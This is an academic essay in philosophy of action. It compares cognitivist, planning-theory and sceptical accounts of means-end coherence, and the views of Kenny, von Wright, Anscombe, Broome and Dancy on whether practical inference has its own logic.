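When someone notices that her beliefs conflict, she should give up whichever belief her evidence supports least. Suppose Ana must decide now if she is to catch the 9:10, and she realises that she hasn't decided to take it. She has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to take it, because introspection is usually reliable about this, and the timetable makes it clear that she needs that train to get to Leeds. By the norms of belief, then, she should conclude that she won't be in Leeds, and thereby give up the trip. Brunero thinks that following these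 norms would mean giving up the end in nearly every case of means-end incoherence. Yet means-end coherence doesn't favour giving up the end, and if anything, most people would expect Ana to get up and catch the train.

This is the problem with the unlocked door again, and it seems to me the most serious objection to the derivation. Velleman could reply that Ana has epistemic freedom here. Her evidence shows that she doesn't intend to take the train *yet*, but she can change that by deciding to take it, and then her belief that she'll be in Leeds will be justified. So the norms for belief don't forbid her to decide. This is a fair reply, but it means that those norms allow her either to go or to give up, so they don't settle which she should do. To settle that, Velleman would appeal to her aim of understanding herself. The rest of us would say that she should think about whether the meeting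 is worth getting up for.

Ratoff, who thinks that reasons for action are a kind of evidence, could say that Ana's record matters. If she usually makes up her mind at the last minute, she has grounds for predicting that she'll do so today. But then a habitual ditherer who notices his own incoherence has evidence that he'll go on dithering. By this standard, he'd be responding well to his situation if he abandoned one project after another, even though his friends complain about that very habit.

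Brunero also objects that cognitivism explains too little. Rationality seems to require people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do, and he says nobody has derived this requirement from norms for belief. Wallace concedes a similar limit in his own account, which covers only means the agent regards as necessary. Starting to write a conference paper tomorrow may be sensible without being strictly necessary, and Wallace thinks whether it is sensible depends on endorsing one's ends as worth pursuing.

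The weaker beliefs don't explain why intentions should be consistent, either. If all Ana needs to believe is that what she intends is possible, she could intend to go to Leeds and also intend not to go, since both are possible. Robert Audi holds that a person who intends to do something believes that she is more likely than not to do it. This excludes that pair but not larger sets. Brunero describes a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four of them at random to take to market. A shopper who knows this has an 80 per cent chance of finding any particular kind. She can therefore believe of each that she'll probably buy it, and all five beliefs can be true. But if she says that she intends to buy apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches today, she seems irrational. (I would want to know whether she means "whichever of them he has", in which case her intentions are fine.)

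One could accept all this and still think that belief closure explains means-end coherence and that the other requirements have some other source. Brunero offers the point only as grounds for suspicion. Still, a theory that explains all the requirements together, as Bratman's does, would be better.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. Ana can't work out the best thing to do at every moment. She also has to coordinate what she does today with what she'll do tomorrow and with what the people in Leeds will do. So she settles some matters in advance. On Monday she decides to be in Leeds by noon on Tuesday, and she can then treat the question as closed.

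A plan like this is partial. Ana doesn't need to decide on Monday which shoes to wear, or even which train to take, and she can fill in the details as she needs them. Her intention to be in Leeds directs this later thinking. It gives her the problem of how to get there, and it rules out some options, such as breakfast with a friend at ten, before she has considered their merits. It also resists reconsideration. If Ana reopened the question every time she felt a little tired, neither she nor anyone else could rely on the plan. But she should reconsider if she learns that the meeting is off.

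Bratman explains the norms of intention by what planning is for. If Ana's intentions conflicted with each other or with her beliefs, she couldn't carry them all out in the world as she takes it to be. If she settled on ends but never on means, her plans would achieve nothing. Philosophers often say that inconsistent beliefs are defective because belief aims at truth. In his later work, Bratman suggests by analogy that inconsistent or means-end incoherent intentions are defective because intentions aim at coordinated, effective control of action.

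Beliefs still matter, because what Ana has to intend depends on what she believes about the trains. But when she neglects the means, her mistake lies in how she controls what she does, and she would be making it even if all her predictions about herself were accurate. This view gives the right result for the cyclist and the man with the log, neither of whom believes that he'll succeed. It also avoids Brunero's objection about which belief to give up. Effective control doesn't in general favour getting up over abandoning the trip, since a planner who drops an end that isn't worth the trouble is still in control. Ana can choose between them by considering the reasons for going.

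Velleman has challenged this. He imagines that he intends to fly to Chicago next Tuesday but often forgets trips he has planned. He asks why he should be obliged to buy a ticket that may well go to waste, rather than compare it with other uses for his money. Bratman and Brunero both reply that he isn't obliged to buy it, because means-end coherence requires only that he buy it *or* give up the trip, which he can do if the ticket looks like a bad investment. Velleman also asks why he shouldn't book a table at a local restaurant for Tuesday evening, if he is agnostic about being in Chicago. Brunero says he may book it as a fallback, to use only if he stays in town. Golfers likewise carry a spare ball even when they fully expect to clear the pond.

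Bratman faces a harder question about individual cases. Planning coherently is a good policy, but applying a good policy is sometimes pointless. Suppose that for an afternoon Ana intends to be in Leeds but doesn't intend to take the train she needs, and that the trip is unimportant and no harm would come even if the plan failed. Bratman has to explain why she is irrational in this case. He knows the danger of what J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is following a rule when the purpose behind it doesn't apply. He answers, in a 2009 paper, that coherence is part of governing oneself. It isn't clear where Ana stands on the trip, so she isn't directing her own conduct with respect to it, and she has reason to want to direct it even when little depends on the outcome. This is plausible for important plans. For a trivial one, I suspect the reason is so slight that "irrational" is a strong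 word for ignoring it.

### Whether there are such norms

That suspicion leads some philosophers to deny that there is anything to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes the question of whether a person has reason to hold an attitude from the question of whether that attitude coheres with her others. Joseph Raz ("The Myth of Instrumental Rationality", 2005) and Niko Kolodny ("The Myth of Practical Consistency", 2008) think that only the first question matters in its own right.

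Raz and Kolodny would say something like this about Ana. If going to Leeds is worth the trouble, whatever makes it worthwhile also gives her reason to take the train, and she is ignoring that reason in failing to intend to take it. If going isn't worth the trouble, she shouldn't intend to go. Either way, she has made a mistake about the trip or the train, and there is no need for a further rule against intending to go without intending to take the train. Raz allows that her capacity to act on her reasons isn't working properly, but he doesn't think she has broken a special norm of instrumental rationality. If he and Kolodny are right, cognitivists and Bratman are both explaining a norm that doesn't exist. To keep the parallel between intention and belief, cognitivists would then have to deny that there is a norm of belief closure, and Kolodny does extend his scepticism to coherence among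 beliefs.

The difficulty arises when a person's reasons leave her free to choose. Suppose Ana has a free Saturday, and Leeds and York are equally appealing. She decides to go to Leeds but doesn't form the intention to buy the ticket she needs. Her reasons allow her to intend to go to Leeds. They also allow her not to buy a Leeds ticket, since York would be just as good. So neither intending to go nor failing to intend to buy the ticket is a mistake by itself, but there seems to be something wrong with combining them. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, raises this difficulty for accounts that derive reasons for the means directly from the reasons for the end.

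If settling on Leeds gave Ana a new reason to buy the ticket, then anyone could create a reason for doing something foolish merely by deciding on it. This is known as the bootstrapping objection. Another suggestion is that her intention matters as evidence that she'll go to Leeds, which makes a Leeds ticket more likely to be useful than a York one. White considers a predictive role of this sort for intention and rejects it. The suggestion does seem to give the wrong result for unreliable people. If Ana knew that she tended to end up in York whatever she had decided, it would imply that she should buy a York ticket while she still intended to go to Leeds.

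This example persuades me that coherence isn't just a by-product of responding to reasons. In his later book *Instrumental Rationality*, Brunero defends means-end coherence as a genuine requirement, one that can't be replaced by separate requirements to have or lack particular attitudes. But he denies that people always *ought* to be coherent, which seems right for the man with the rum. Like Bratman, he tries to explain the requirement by a constitutive aim of intention. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, also rejects both reductions. He holds that part of practical rationality is structural and comes neither from apparent reasons nor from the requirements on belief, but he thinks we can do without the notion of instrumental rationality.

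Carlos Núñez's doubt is more limited. He accepts that rationality may require coherence but thinks philosophers have misstated the requirements by assuming that people should always form their intentions in light of what they believe outright. Suppose you believe your blood type is O-positive because several doctors have told you so. You can simply tell a student who asks for a survey. But if a paramedic who is about to give you a transfusion asks, and a ten-dollar test would settle the matter, you should take the test. You may be just as convinced as before, but the stakes are now so high that you should take account of the small chance that you are wrong.

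Núñez applies this to a zoo vet who intends to save a newborn gorilla with a failing organ. She believes that it will die unless she intends to give it a transplant from its sibling, which would seriously harm the sibling. She decides against the transplant and chooses an experimental treatment that has rarely worked. This violates means-end coherence, because she doesn't intend what she believes she must intend to save the newborn, but she seems perfectly sensible. Núñez gives a similar example against the requirement not to intend what one believes one won't do. A fisherman hears that a storm is coming and believes, correctly given his evidence, that he won't reach the shore before it hits. He heads for the shore anyway, plans his route, and gives up fishing for the day.

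The obvious reply is that the vet doesn't believe that only the transplant will save the gorilla, just that nothing else is at all likely to. Núñez answers that the vet can believe both, and that a person can refuse to bet heavily on something she believes. I find the fisherman example more convincing than the vet example, because it is hard to imagine the vet choosing the treatment while thinking, without qualification, that it won't work. Even so, the blood test example shows that a person can reasonably set aside a belief when deciding what to do, and the requirements as philosophers usually state them don't allow for that.

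Núñez's examples don't affect Brunero's version of the derivation, because its requirements mention only what a person is *certain* of. They are a bigger problem for the version that begins with Ana's belief that she'll be in Leeds. Núñez suggests that coherence requirements should refer to whatever a person takes for granted in deliberating, whether or not she believes it. What she may take for granted depends partly on what she stands to lose, as it did for the patient. A cognitivist who accepted this would have to derive means-end coherence from norms for making assumptions, and those norms are already partly practical.

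## Whether practical inference has its own logic

Means-end coherence restricts which attitudes Ana may hold together. It doesn't settle how she should reason from one attitude to another, or whether that step is ever a valid inference. In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If some good practical inferences follow rules that would be fallacies in theoretical reasoning, then the two kinds of reasoning differ in a straightforward sense, whatever an intention is.

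### From a goal to what would secure it

Suppose that on Saturdays two trains would get Ana to Leeds by noon, the 8:40 and the 9:10. She might reason:

- Goal: I am to be in Leeds by noon.
- Belief: If I take the 9:10, I'll be in Leeds by noon.
- Conclusion: I'll take the 9:10.

Ana needs to be in Leeds by noon, and the 9:10 train would get her there, so she decides to take it. Nothing seems wrong with her reasoning. But her friend can't infer that she'll take the 9:10 from knowing that she'll be in Leeds by noon and that the 9:10 would get her there, because she may take the 8:40. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

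Anthony Kenny devised a logic for inferences like hers in his 1966 paper "Practical Inference". Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains that Kenny began with what rules of inference are for. The rules of deduction keep people from passing from something true to something false. Kenny thought that the rules of practical reasoning should keep them from passing from a plan that will satisfy their desires to one that won't. He called a plan satisfactory, relative to certain goals, if carrying it out would secure them. His rule is then:

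From the goal G! and the beliefs B, infer the plan P! whenever P and B together entail G.

The exclamation mark turns a statement of how things are into what Kenny called a fiat, a statement of how things are to be. If P is "I take the 9:10", P! is something like "Let me take the 9:10". Ana's inference passes the test, because "I take the 9:10" and her belief about the train together entail "I'm in Leeds by noon". She reasons from the goal to the plan that entails it, so Kenny's logic reverses the ordinary one. Some steps need no further belief. Someone whose goal is to hug somebody may settle on hugging Fred, since hugging Fred entails hugging somebody. But a detective can't conclude that Fred stole the silver just from knowing that somebody did.

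### Drastic means and further goals

Kenny's rule requires only that a plan would secure the goal, so it permits some alarming plans. Suppose a man wants no mice in his kitchen. Burning his house down would achieve this, so by the rule he may infer that he is to burn it down. The rule also allows him to add unrelated actions to a plan. If setting a trap would get rid of the mice, so would setting a trap and insulting his neighbour. Anscombe thought it absurd that such arbitrary additions should follow.

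Kenny replied that the rule permits these plans without requiring them, and that anyone who objects to a plan has left out one of his goals. If the man minds losing his house, he must reason from the goal of keeping it as well. A satisfactory plan must then achieve both goals, and burning the house down achieves only one. On Kenny's account, adding a goal can therefore undo a practical conclusion, unlike a valid deduction, which stays valid whatever premises are added.

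In Anscombe's example, a man over sixty believes that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripes are full of it. He sees some tripes and takes them. Small points out that the man may be a vegetarian or full, that tripes are relatively high in cholesterol, and that somebody else may have a claim on these. Kenny can reply that such facts bear on the conclusion only through the man's other goals. The cholesterol, for example, counts against the tripes if the man wants to keep his own level down.

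Kenny's account of practical inference relies throughout on ordinary entailment, read backwards from a goal G to a plan P that entails it. This explains two features that may seem to call for a separate logic. A plan can be padded because, if P entails G, then P together with anything else also entails G. A further goal H can undo a conclusion because P may entail G without entailing G and H together.

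The padding is also weaker evidence against him than Anscombe suggests. "It's raining" entails "It's raining or the bank is shut", and nobody reasons like that either. Small himself remarks that it is hard to make sense of someone believing such a disjunction on that ground. So a logic can permit pointless steps without being mistaken. The burning house is a worse problem, because Kenny's remedy requires a list of everything the man cares about, and people usually discover what they care about by considering a plan and finding that they object to it. Anthony Price, in *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004), mentions a shortcut in which the agent adds the clause that nothing excludes her doing the thing. People do this in practice, but the agent must already have weighed the objections to know that the clause is true, and Kenny's rule doesn't help her with that.

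People also have goals that they can't all reach, so no plan is satisfactory relative to all of them. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes a looser standard, on which a plan should satisfy at least some important ends, be consistent with others, and conflict with as few as possible. Since a rational plan may sacrifice some desires, even an inference to a necessary means can fail. For example, Ana may want to reach Leeds but reject the only way to get there because it would require giving up something she wants more.

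That paper compares adopting a plan with inferring an explanation, which bears on Kenny's claim to have found something distinctively practical. Someone who sees a wet street may conclude that it has rained, because rain would have made it wet. She too reasons backwards, from a result to something that would be enough to produce it. Such inferences are theoretical, and they are often good even though they aren't deductively valid. *Reasoning about Means* traces the reversed direction of practical reasoning to the opposite directions of fit of belief and desire. This can't be the whole explanation if some reasoning towards beliefs also runs backwards. Direction of fit does better at explaining ties. Ana may pick either of two equally good trains, while someone with two equally good explanations of the wet street has to wait for more evidence.

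### What a goal requires

Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Inferencia práctica*, a Spanish translation of another essay called "Practical Inference", credits Aristotle with noticing a peculiar kind of reasoning that logicians had ignored or misinterpreted. Von Wright built his own account on necessary means. The schema he is best known for comes from his *Explanation and Understanding* (1971):

- A intends to bring about p.
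- A considers that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
- Therefore, A sets himself to do a.

Von Wright put the schema in the third person, with a last line that describes the agent as setting out to act, because he wanted to use it to explain people's actions. Someone who sees Ana hurrying to the station on a weekday, when only the 9:10 will do, can explain her hurry by supplying the first two lines.

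Kenny's rule doesn't allow an inference to a means that is merely necessary. Ana can't reach Leeds without leaving the house, but leaving the house won't get her to Leeds by itself, so it isn't a satisfactory plan. Anscombe complained that Kenny's logic "curiously and comically excludes" such steps. Kenny thought it was right to exclude them. Small shows how Kenny could allow a necessary step, provided it is inferred together with the other steps that complete a sufficient plan. There is no point in starting the car, for example, if the garage door won't open. Small's proposal seems right, and it suggests that sufficiency is the more basic notion, since a necessary step is worth taking only as part of a plan that works.

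The table sets out both accounts beside an ordinary forecast.

| | Starting point | Belief | Conclusion | What ordinary logic guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's forecast | Ana takes the 9:10 | If she takes it, she'll be in Leeds by noon | She'll be in Leeds by noon | If the first two are true, so is the conclusion |
| Kenny | Goal of being in Leeds by noon | If she takes the 9:10, she'll be in Leeds by noon | Plan to take the 9:10 | If she carries out the plan and the belief is true, she reaches the goal |
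| Von Wright | Intention to be in Leeds by noon | She can't be there unless she takes the 9:10 | She sets out to take it | If she reaches the goal and the belief is true, she has taken the 9:10 |

Von Wright's pattern fits deduction more comfortably than Kenny's, but it covers fewer cases. A hungry person may eat a sandwich when she could have eaten something else. One might try to fit such cases into the pattern by making the goal more specific. She must have had some reason for choosing the sandwich, perhaps that it was the quickest option, so her goal was really to eat as quickly as possible, and the sandwich was necessary for that. Small replies that a person may choose between two options for no reason at all. Even if she prefers the quicker one, she needn't have been aiming to eat as quickly as possible, since she could have chosen the tastier one without giving up any goal she had.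 He suspects that the supposed rule of always taking the best means is a "middle-class pathology" of people who agonise over consumer reports.

Necessary conditions for a goal also include things that aren't means to it. Petra can't fly to Paris without polluting. If the fact that a goal requires something were enough to justify setting out to do it, she should set out to pollute. Kenny's rule doesn't have this consequence, because polluting wouldn't get her to Paris. Von Wright could reply that "unless he does a" refers only to acts that help bring the goal about. But then the schema depends on the notion of a means, which the logic of "if" and "unless" doesn't supply.

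If "therefore" in the schema's last line means that the conclusion really follows, nobody can satisfy the first two lines and fail to act, so means-end incoherence is impossible rather than irrational. Von Wright made exceptions for agents who forget the time or are prevented from acting, but Ana may dither until the train has left even when neither exception applies. Sometimes this will be because she no longer intended to go, but if we say so every time, we make the schema valid by deciding what to call an intention. Much of Anscombe's own essay on the subject attacks the idea that logic compels people in this way. A person can fail to believe what follows from her beliefs, even when logic shows that it follows, and she can likewise fail to take the steps that her goals require.

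### One set of facts and two uses

Anscombe wrote that essay in 1974 as a discussion of von Wright, and it now bears the title "Practical Inference", like his and Kenny's. In *Intention* she had held that practical reasoning has a different form from theoretical reasoning. *The Inference to the Best Means* (1976) accordingly groups her with Kenny, as someone who thinks that practical reasoning permits inferences with no theoretical analogue. In the essay she takes much of this back. Her example uses two conditionals:

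- If plants are fed with substances XYZ, there will be spectacular plant growth.
- If substances XYZ are in the soil, the plants will be fed by them.

A botanist who finds XYZ in the soil can predict spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can put XYZ in the soil. Both rely on the same two conditionals, connected in the same way, but the gardener's reasoning ends where the botanist's begins. Anscombe says they differ in "the different service to which they are put". Small compares Kenny's original claim that the two kinds of reasoning have different logics to saying that the road from Thebes to Athens is a different road from the one from Athens to Thebes. Kenny later agreed with Anscombe, writing in 1989 that theoretical and practical reasoning exploit the same logic through different patterns of inference. He had already accepted, in *Will, Freedom and Power*, that satisfactoriness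 relates only states of affairs that would satisfy a want. As *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* reports, he conceded that the logic of satisfactoriness was "a wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers" unless it was supplemented by a logic of how to describe actions.

On Anscombe's account, a goal such as the gardener's wish for growth determines how a reasoner uses her premises but isn't one of them. Anscombe's example is a farmer who goes to the Hereford market because it has good Jersey cows. His premise is that fact about the market, which someone who wanted to ruin the farm could use as a reason to stay away. Adding the premise "I want a Jersey cow" wouldn't determine what he does, because people could use that fact in different ways too. In another example, which she credits to Anselm Müller, a woman goes to a psychiatrist because she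 wants to kill her parents. That want is a premise of her reasoning, but the want that moves her is to be rid of the trouble.

Anscombe also thinks that practical reasoning can be valid in a sense close to the usual one. In *Intention*, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. He may choose his means flawlessly even though his end is bad, just as a deduction may be valid even though a premise is false. Anscombe says that the goodness of the end plays the role in practical reasoning that the truth of the premises plays in theoretical reasoning. The parallel is not exact, because true premises guarantee the truth of what follows from them, but a good end and a true belief about how to achieve it don't guarantee that the means is good. Eating tripe for one's health, for example, may be wrong because the tripe belongs to someone else.

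Price doubts that steps from one intention to another are logical inferences, since a logical inference can be reversed to run from the denial of its conclusion to the denial of its premise. A man who means to avoid a hangover may conclude that he won't drink five double whiskies. The reversed inference goes from "I'll drink five double whiskies" to "I'll have a hangover", which is a forecast, because deciding to drink the whiskies doesn't make a hangover his aim. Small answers that the drinker only has to give up the aim of avoiding one. Giving up an aim differs from adopting the opposite aim, just as ceasing to believe something differs from believing that it is false. This answer supports Anscombe, because the logical relation between the whiskies and the hangover holds in both directions and the asymmetry comes from what it is to have an aim.

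Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, agrees that ordinary logic is enough, but he counts less as inference. Even if we call an intention such as "I will clean the garage" realised or unrealised rather than true or false, it is realised just when it is true that the speaker cleans the garage. The new values therefore match truth and falsity, and the same deductions preserve them. Aune is arguing partly against Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who thought that intentions need special contents of their own. But Aune thinks that deduction can't select one of several adequate alternatives. If two trains would do, Ana chooses the 9:10 rather than deducing that she'll take it, and he calls such choices "logically free acts". Anscombe would still call the choice the conclusion of an inference, because Ana's ground for it is the connection between that train and Leeds. The dispute is partly about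 the word "inference", although Anscombe's usage has the advantage of explaining what Ana would get wrong if she chose a train that arrived at one o'clock.

### The same contents under different attitudes

John Broome found a different way to use one logic for both kinds of reasoning. According to Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, practical reasoning from an end to a necessary means is correct when the contents of the person's attitudes form a valid inference. Suppose someone reasons:

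- I'm going to attend the conference.
- I'll attend it only if I register beforehand.
- So I'm going to register beforehand.

If all three lines express beliefs, this is a valid piece of theoretical reasoning. If the first and last express intentions instead, it is practical reasoning with the same contents but different attitudes. Someone who believes a content takes it to be true, while someone who intends it is set on making it true. Broome recognised that this account works only for necessary means. If a person could attend without registering, for instance by giving a talk, the contents would no longer entail that she'll register.

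The account also has trouble with necessary means, and Broome himself gives the best counterexamples. In one, you intend to attend a conference and believe that you won't attend unless you register, but you have left registration to your secretary because you are hopeless at administration. You can correctly believe that you'll be registered, but it would be a mistake to form the intention to register. In the other, you'll get to the conference only if a colleague gives you a lift, and he is so efficient that he'll make sure you register. Registering is then a side effect of your means of getting there. The contents are as valid as before, but the practical reasoning is still incorrect.

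Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, therefore requires you to have two more beliefs: that if you didn't register, you would fail to attend because of that, and that if you didn't intend to register, you would fail to register because of that. He thinks the simpler version looks correct only because the same English sentence can express an intention or a belief, so readers hear the theoretical inference, which is valid. These examples show a difference between belief and intention that the 2002 account missed. It makes sense to believe what you see to follow from your beliefs, but not to intend everything that follows from what you intend.

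In Broome's later account, the rules of reasoning apply to a content together with an attitude, such as <I shall attend the conference; intention>. Reasoning is correct when rationality permits a person to base the concluding attitude on the ones she starts from. Broome prefers permissions to requirements like means-end coherence because requirements have no direction. Someone who intends to attend the conference but doesn't intend to register could become coherent by ceasing to believe that she needs to register, but it would be absurd to call that correct reasoning.

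Broome treats theoretical reasoning in the same way. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, may follow from the axioms of arithmetic. Even if it does, nobody may correctly reason directly from the axioms to the conjecture, because nobody knows whether it follows. Valid contents are therefore not enough for correct theoretical reasoning either. Broome admits that he has little to say about what makes it permissible to base one intention on another. His later account fits the cases better than the earlier one, but it explains less, because the permissions it relies on include much of what we wanted to understand.

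Jonathan Dancy was one of the critics who led Broome to change his mind, and they still disagree. Dancy denies that practical reasoning is inferential, and according to Small his account does without the notions of premise, conclusion, inference and validity. On this account, the people waiting in Leeds, Ana's promise and the time of the train together favour her boarding it, but they don't entail anything about what she does. She responds to them by boarding. Dancy still thinks practical and theoretical reasoning are "in all essentials pretty much indistinguishable", since believing is also a response to considerations that favour it. Broome too sees a close parallel, but he models both on something like inference, while Dancy thinks that even theoretical reasoning is more than following rules of inference.

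Part of their dispute concerns whether an action can be the conclusion of practical reasoning. Brunero, in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, describes someone who wants to read, decides to turn on the light, and finds that his arm is paralysed. His reasoning seems complete even though he never flips the switch, which supports Broome's view that it ends in an intention. Dancy replies that, by the same argument, theoretical reasoning would end before belief, because a person can conclude that he ought to believe something and still fail to believe it. Brunero answers that most reasoning doesn't include a thought about what one ought to believe. If someone believes P, and believes that Q is true if P is, but is interrupted before believing Q, he hasn't finished reasoning. Brunero seems right, but the dispute has little effect on whether practical inference has its own logic. Even if Ana's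 reasoning ends in her boarding the train, "Ana takes the 9:10" describes what she does, and we can use logic to relate that description to her goal.

Dancy is more convincing when he says that considerations usually support an action without entailing it. Ana can't use Kenny's rule or von Wright's to decide whether the 8:40 or the 9:10 is the better choice. But she can respond to the merits of both trains while relying on an ordinary inference about which trains would get her there. Dancy also claims that the case for a means is stronger if the means is necessary as well as sufficient, but Small disagrees. If the railway cancels the 8:40, Ana loses the case for taking that train, and missing the 9:10 becomes worse for her, but the 9:10 is no better a way of getting to Leeds than it was before.

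### Means and sufficient conditions

A better argument for a separate logic starts from a gap in Anscombe's account. She concedes that the validity of practical inference isn't purely formal, because a sufficient condition is not always a means. Taking the 9:10 and humming a tune is sufficient for taking the 9:10, but it isn't a way of taking it. In formal logic, "If I steal a car, Hume died in 1776" counts as true because Hume did die then, but no one can bring about his death in 1776 by stealing a car. Small proposes to close the gap with a special connective, "doing A → doing B", which expresses the thought that one can do B by means of doing A. He thinks this thought is entirely practical.

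He has two main reasons. One is that the thought often depends on recognising something in front of you. Someone who knows that cutting the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm a bomb can't use this knowledge until she can tell that it is *this* wire. But a bystander who wants to predict what will happen when a technician cuts the wire in his hand also has to know which wire it is. Both kinds of reasoning require applying general knowledge to particular things.

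The other reason is that some practical premises are about abilities that consist partly in knowledge. If dialling 4071 opens a safe, it does so whether or not anyone knows it, but someone who doesn't know the number can't open the safe *by* dialling it, except by luck. So whether "I can open it by dialling 4071" is true depends partly on whether the speaker knows that dialling 4071 would open it. Most facts that people reason about aren't like this. But the speaker's accomplice can believe the same thing about her and infer that the safe will soon be open, so such premises may have an unusual subject matter without requiring a new rule of inference. Broome treats the difference between means and side effects similarly, by putting "because" into what the person believes.

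So practical reasoning doesn't seem to need its own logic. But a cognitivist can't conclude from this that practical reasoning is theoretical, because the gardener and the botanist use the same logical connections differently. If both learn that the soil contains no XYZ, the botanist withdraws his forecast, and the gardener goes out to buy some XYZ.

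## Mistakes in action and mistakes in belief

The botanist and the gardener respond differently to the same discovery about the soil. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe had already based an argument on this kind of difference. She held that practical thought differs from theoretical thought in form, even when both are about the same things. In a later essay on inference, she took back part of what she had said about form, but her argument from mistakes doesn't depend on that part.

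### The shopper and the detective

A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same. But suppose the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. Anscombe remarks that if his wife pointed this out, he would hardly reply by correcting the word on the list. His mistake was in what he bought. If the detective has written "butter" when the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

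Not every mismatch is the shopper's mistake in this sense. If someone in Oxford puts tackle for catching sharks on his list and comes back without it, his mistake was in writing the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention therefore excludes failures that come from a false belief about the means or about what is possible. Anscombe's purest example is a man who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. She accepts that what he said was false, but says the mistake is one of performance, not judgment, because he was supposed to do what he said.

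The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the book describes the contrast between the lists as one of direction of fit, an idea many philosophers trace to this passage. But this description is incomplete, because a mismatch need not involve a mistake. If Ana wants a sunny day and it rains, the world doesn't match her desire, yet nobody has made one. Frost thinks the apparent symmetry of direction of fit hides real differences between practical and theoretical thought. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix suggests one. A tree is what it is whatever anyone thinks about it, while an action depends on the agent's own thought of it, which is why someone who sleepwalks through the same movements isn't acting. On Fix's view, theoretical thought doesn't have this relation to its object, even in reverse.

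### Reasoning about mince pies

Anscombe complained that philosophers usually took practical reasoning to be ordinary reasoning with a special kind of conclusion, such as "I ought to take the 9:10". By ordinary reasoning she meant reasoning from premises that are supposed to show that the conclusion is true. She replied that if a conclusion about what one ought to do were enough to create a new kind of reasoning, there might as well be a mince-pie syllogism for reasoning about mince pies. Ethics matters more than mince pies, but that doesn't give it a different kind of reasoning. Small makes the same point with history, economics and biology, which also have their own subject matter.

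This is a good reason not to call the adviser's reasoning practical just because it ends in "Ana ought to take the 9:10". But it doesn't refute someone who accepts the consequence, as Joseph Raz does. Fix quotes Raz's claim that "there is no distinctive form of reasoning called practical reasoning". So Anscombe also has to say what the difference in form is. In *Intention*, she answers that a person concludes practical reasoning by doing something, and that the premises show the point of doing it. That people are waiting in Leeds and that the 9:10 would get Ana there shows what would be good about boarding the train, though it hardly proves that she'll board it.

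### The question "Why?"

Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks Ana why she is hurrying, she can give the reason that people are waiting for her. Someone who knocked a cup off a table can also answer "Why?" by saying he was startled, but that is a cause, not a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply in this sense if the person replies "I didn't know I was doing that", but it does if he says "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket applies when he has none. Anscombe warns in *Intention* that this account could be circular, since it is hard to explain what a reason for acting is without using the notion of an action.

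The question also separates intentions from predictions, as it did for the student who was going to fail her exam. If someone says "I'm going to be sick", the answer gives a cause, such as a bad oyster. If he says "I'm going for a walk", the answer gives the purpose of the walk or what is attractive about it.

Asking "Why?" repeatedly brings out the structure of an action. Anscombe's man with the poisoned water is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, pumping because he is filling the cistern of a house, and filling it because he is poisoning the people inside. She says this is one action with four descriptions, each related to the next as means to end. A practical syllogism sets out this order. It needn't record anything that went through the man's mind, and Anscombe thought it would be "quite absurd" to read Aristotle's examples as records of actual thoughts. But the man must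 know the order, because if he didn't know the water was poisoned, he would still be pumping intentionally but wouldn't be poisoning anyone intentionally.

### Practical knowledge

Anscombe says the man knows he is pumping "without observation". You usually know what you are writing on a blackboard without looking, but you have to look to find out what someone else is writing. She allows that such knowledge often rests partly on what the agent can see. Ana has to look for the right platform, but she doesn't have to look at herself to learn that she is on her way to Leeds.

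A spectator's knowledge comes from the thing he knows about. The friend knows that Ana is boarding because he sees her do it. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas and calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Most interpreters take her to mean a formal cause, which is what makes something the kind of thing it is. A woman climbing into a railway carriage could be setting off for Leeds, helping a friend with a suitcase or sheltering from the rain, and which of these she is doing depends on how she understands what she is doing. According to Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, this explains why the shopper's mistake is in his performance. His understanding of what he is doing makes the action what it is, and so sets the standard that the action has to meet. They add that interpreters disagree about whether Anscombe thought practical knowledge was also an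 efficient cause, one that helps bring the action about.

Anscombe illustrates the idea with a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see, purely by giving orders. Someone speculating about how to put up such a building can leave many points open, but the director has to settle everything in the right order. If the builders follow his orders, he knows what they are doing, and a passer-by can know the same thing by looking.

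Frey (2023) ties practical knowledge more closely to the reasons for acting. She thinks that knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing the supposed good of doing it, and that one can lay out an intentional action as a valid practical argument whose premises show that good. Her account fits Ana, who would describe her journey by saying what it is for. It is harder to apply to someone drumming his fingers for no particular reason, but Frey claims only to describe the typical case.

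### Later accounts of the difference in form

Candace Vogler derives the forms of practical reasoning from the way actions divide into steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason and the structure of actions, she thinks that a person who has a reason to do something almost always has a reason of the form "this is a step towards finishing what I'm doing". People can ignore other kinds of reasons, such as those that appeal to pleasure, but not this kind, because without it their steps wouldn't form an action. The poisoner at the pump has such a reason for every stroke. Vogler therefore concludes that someone can be thoroughly immoral without being irrational.

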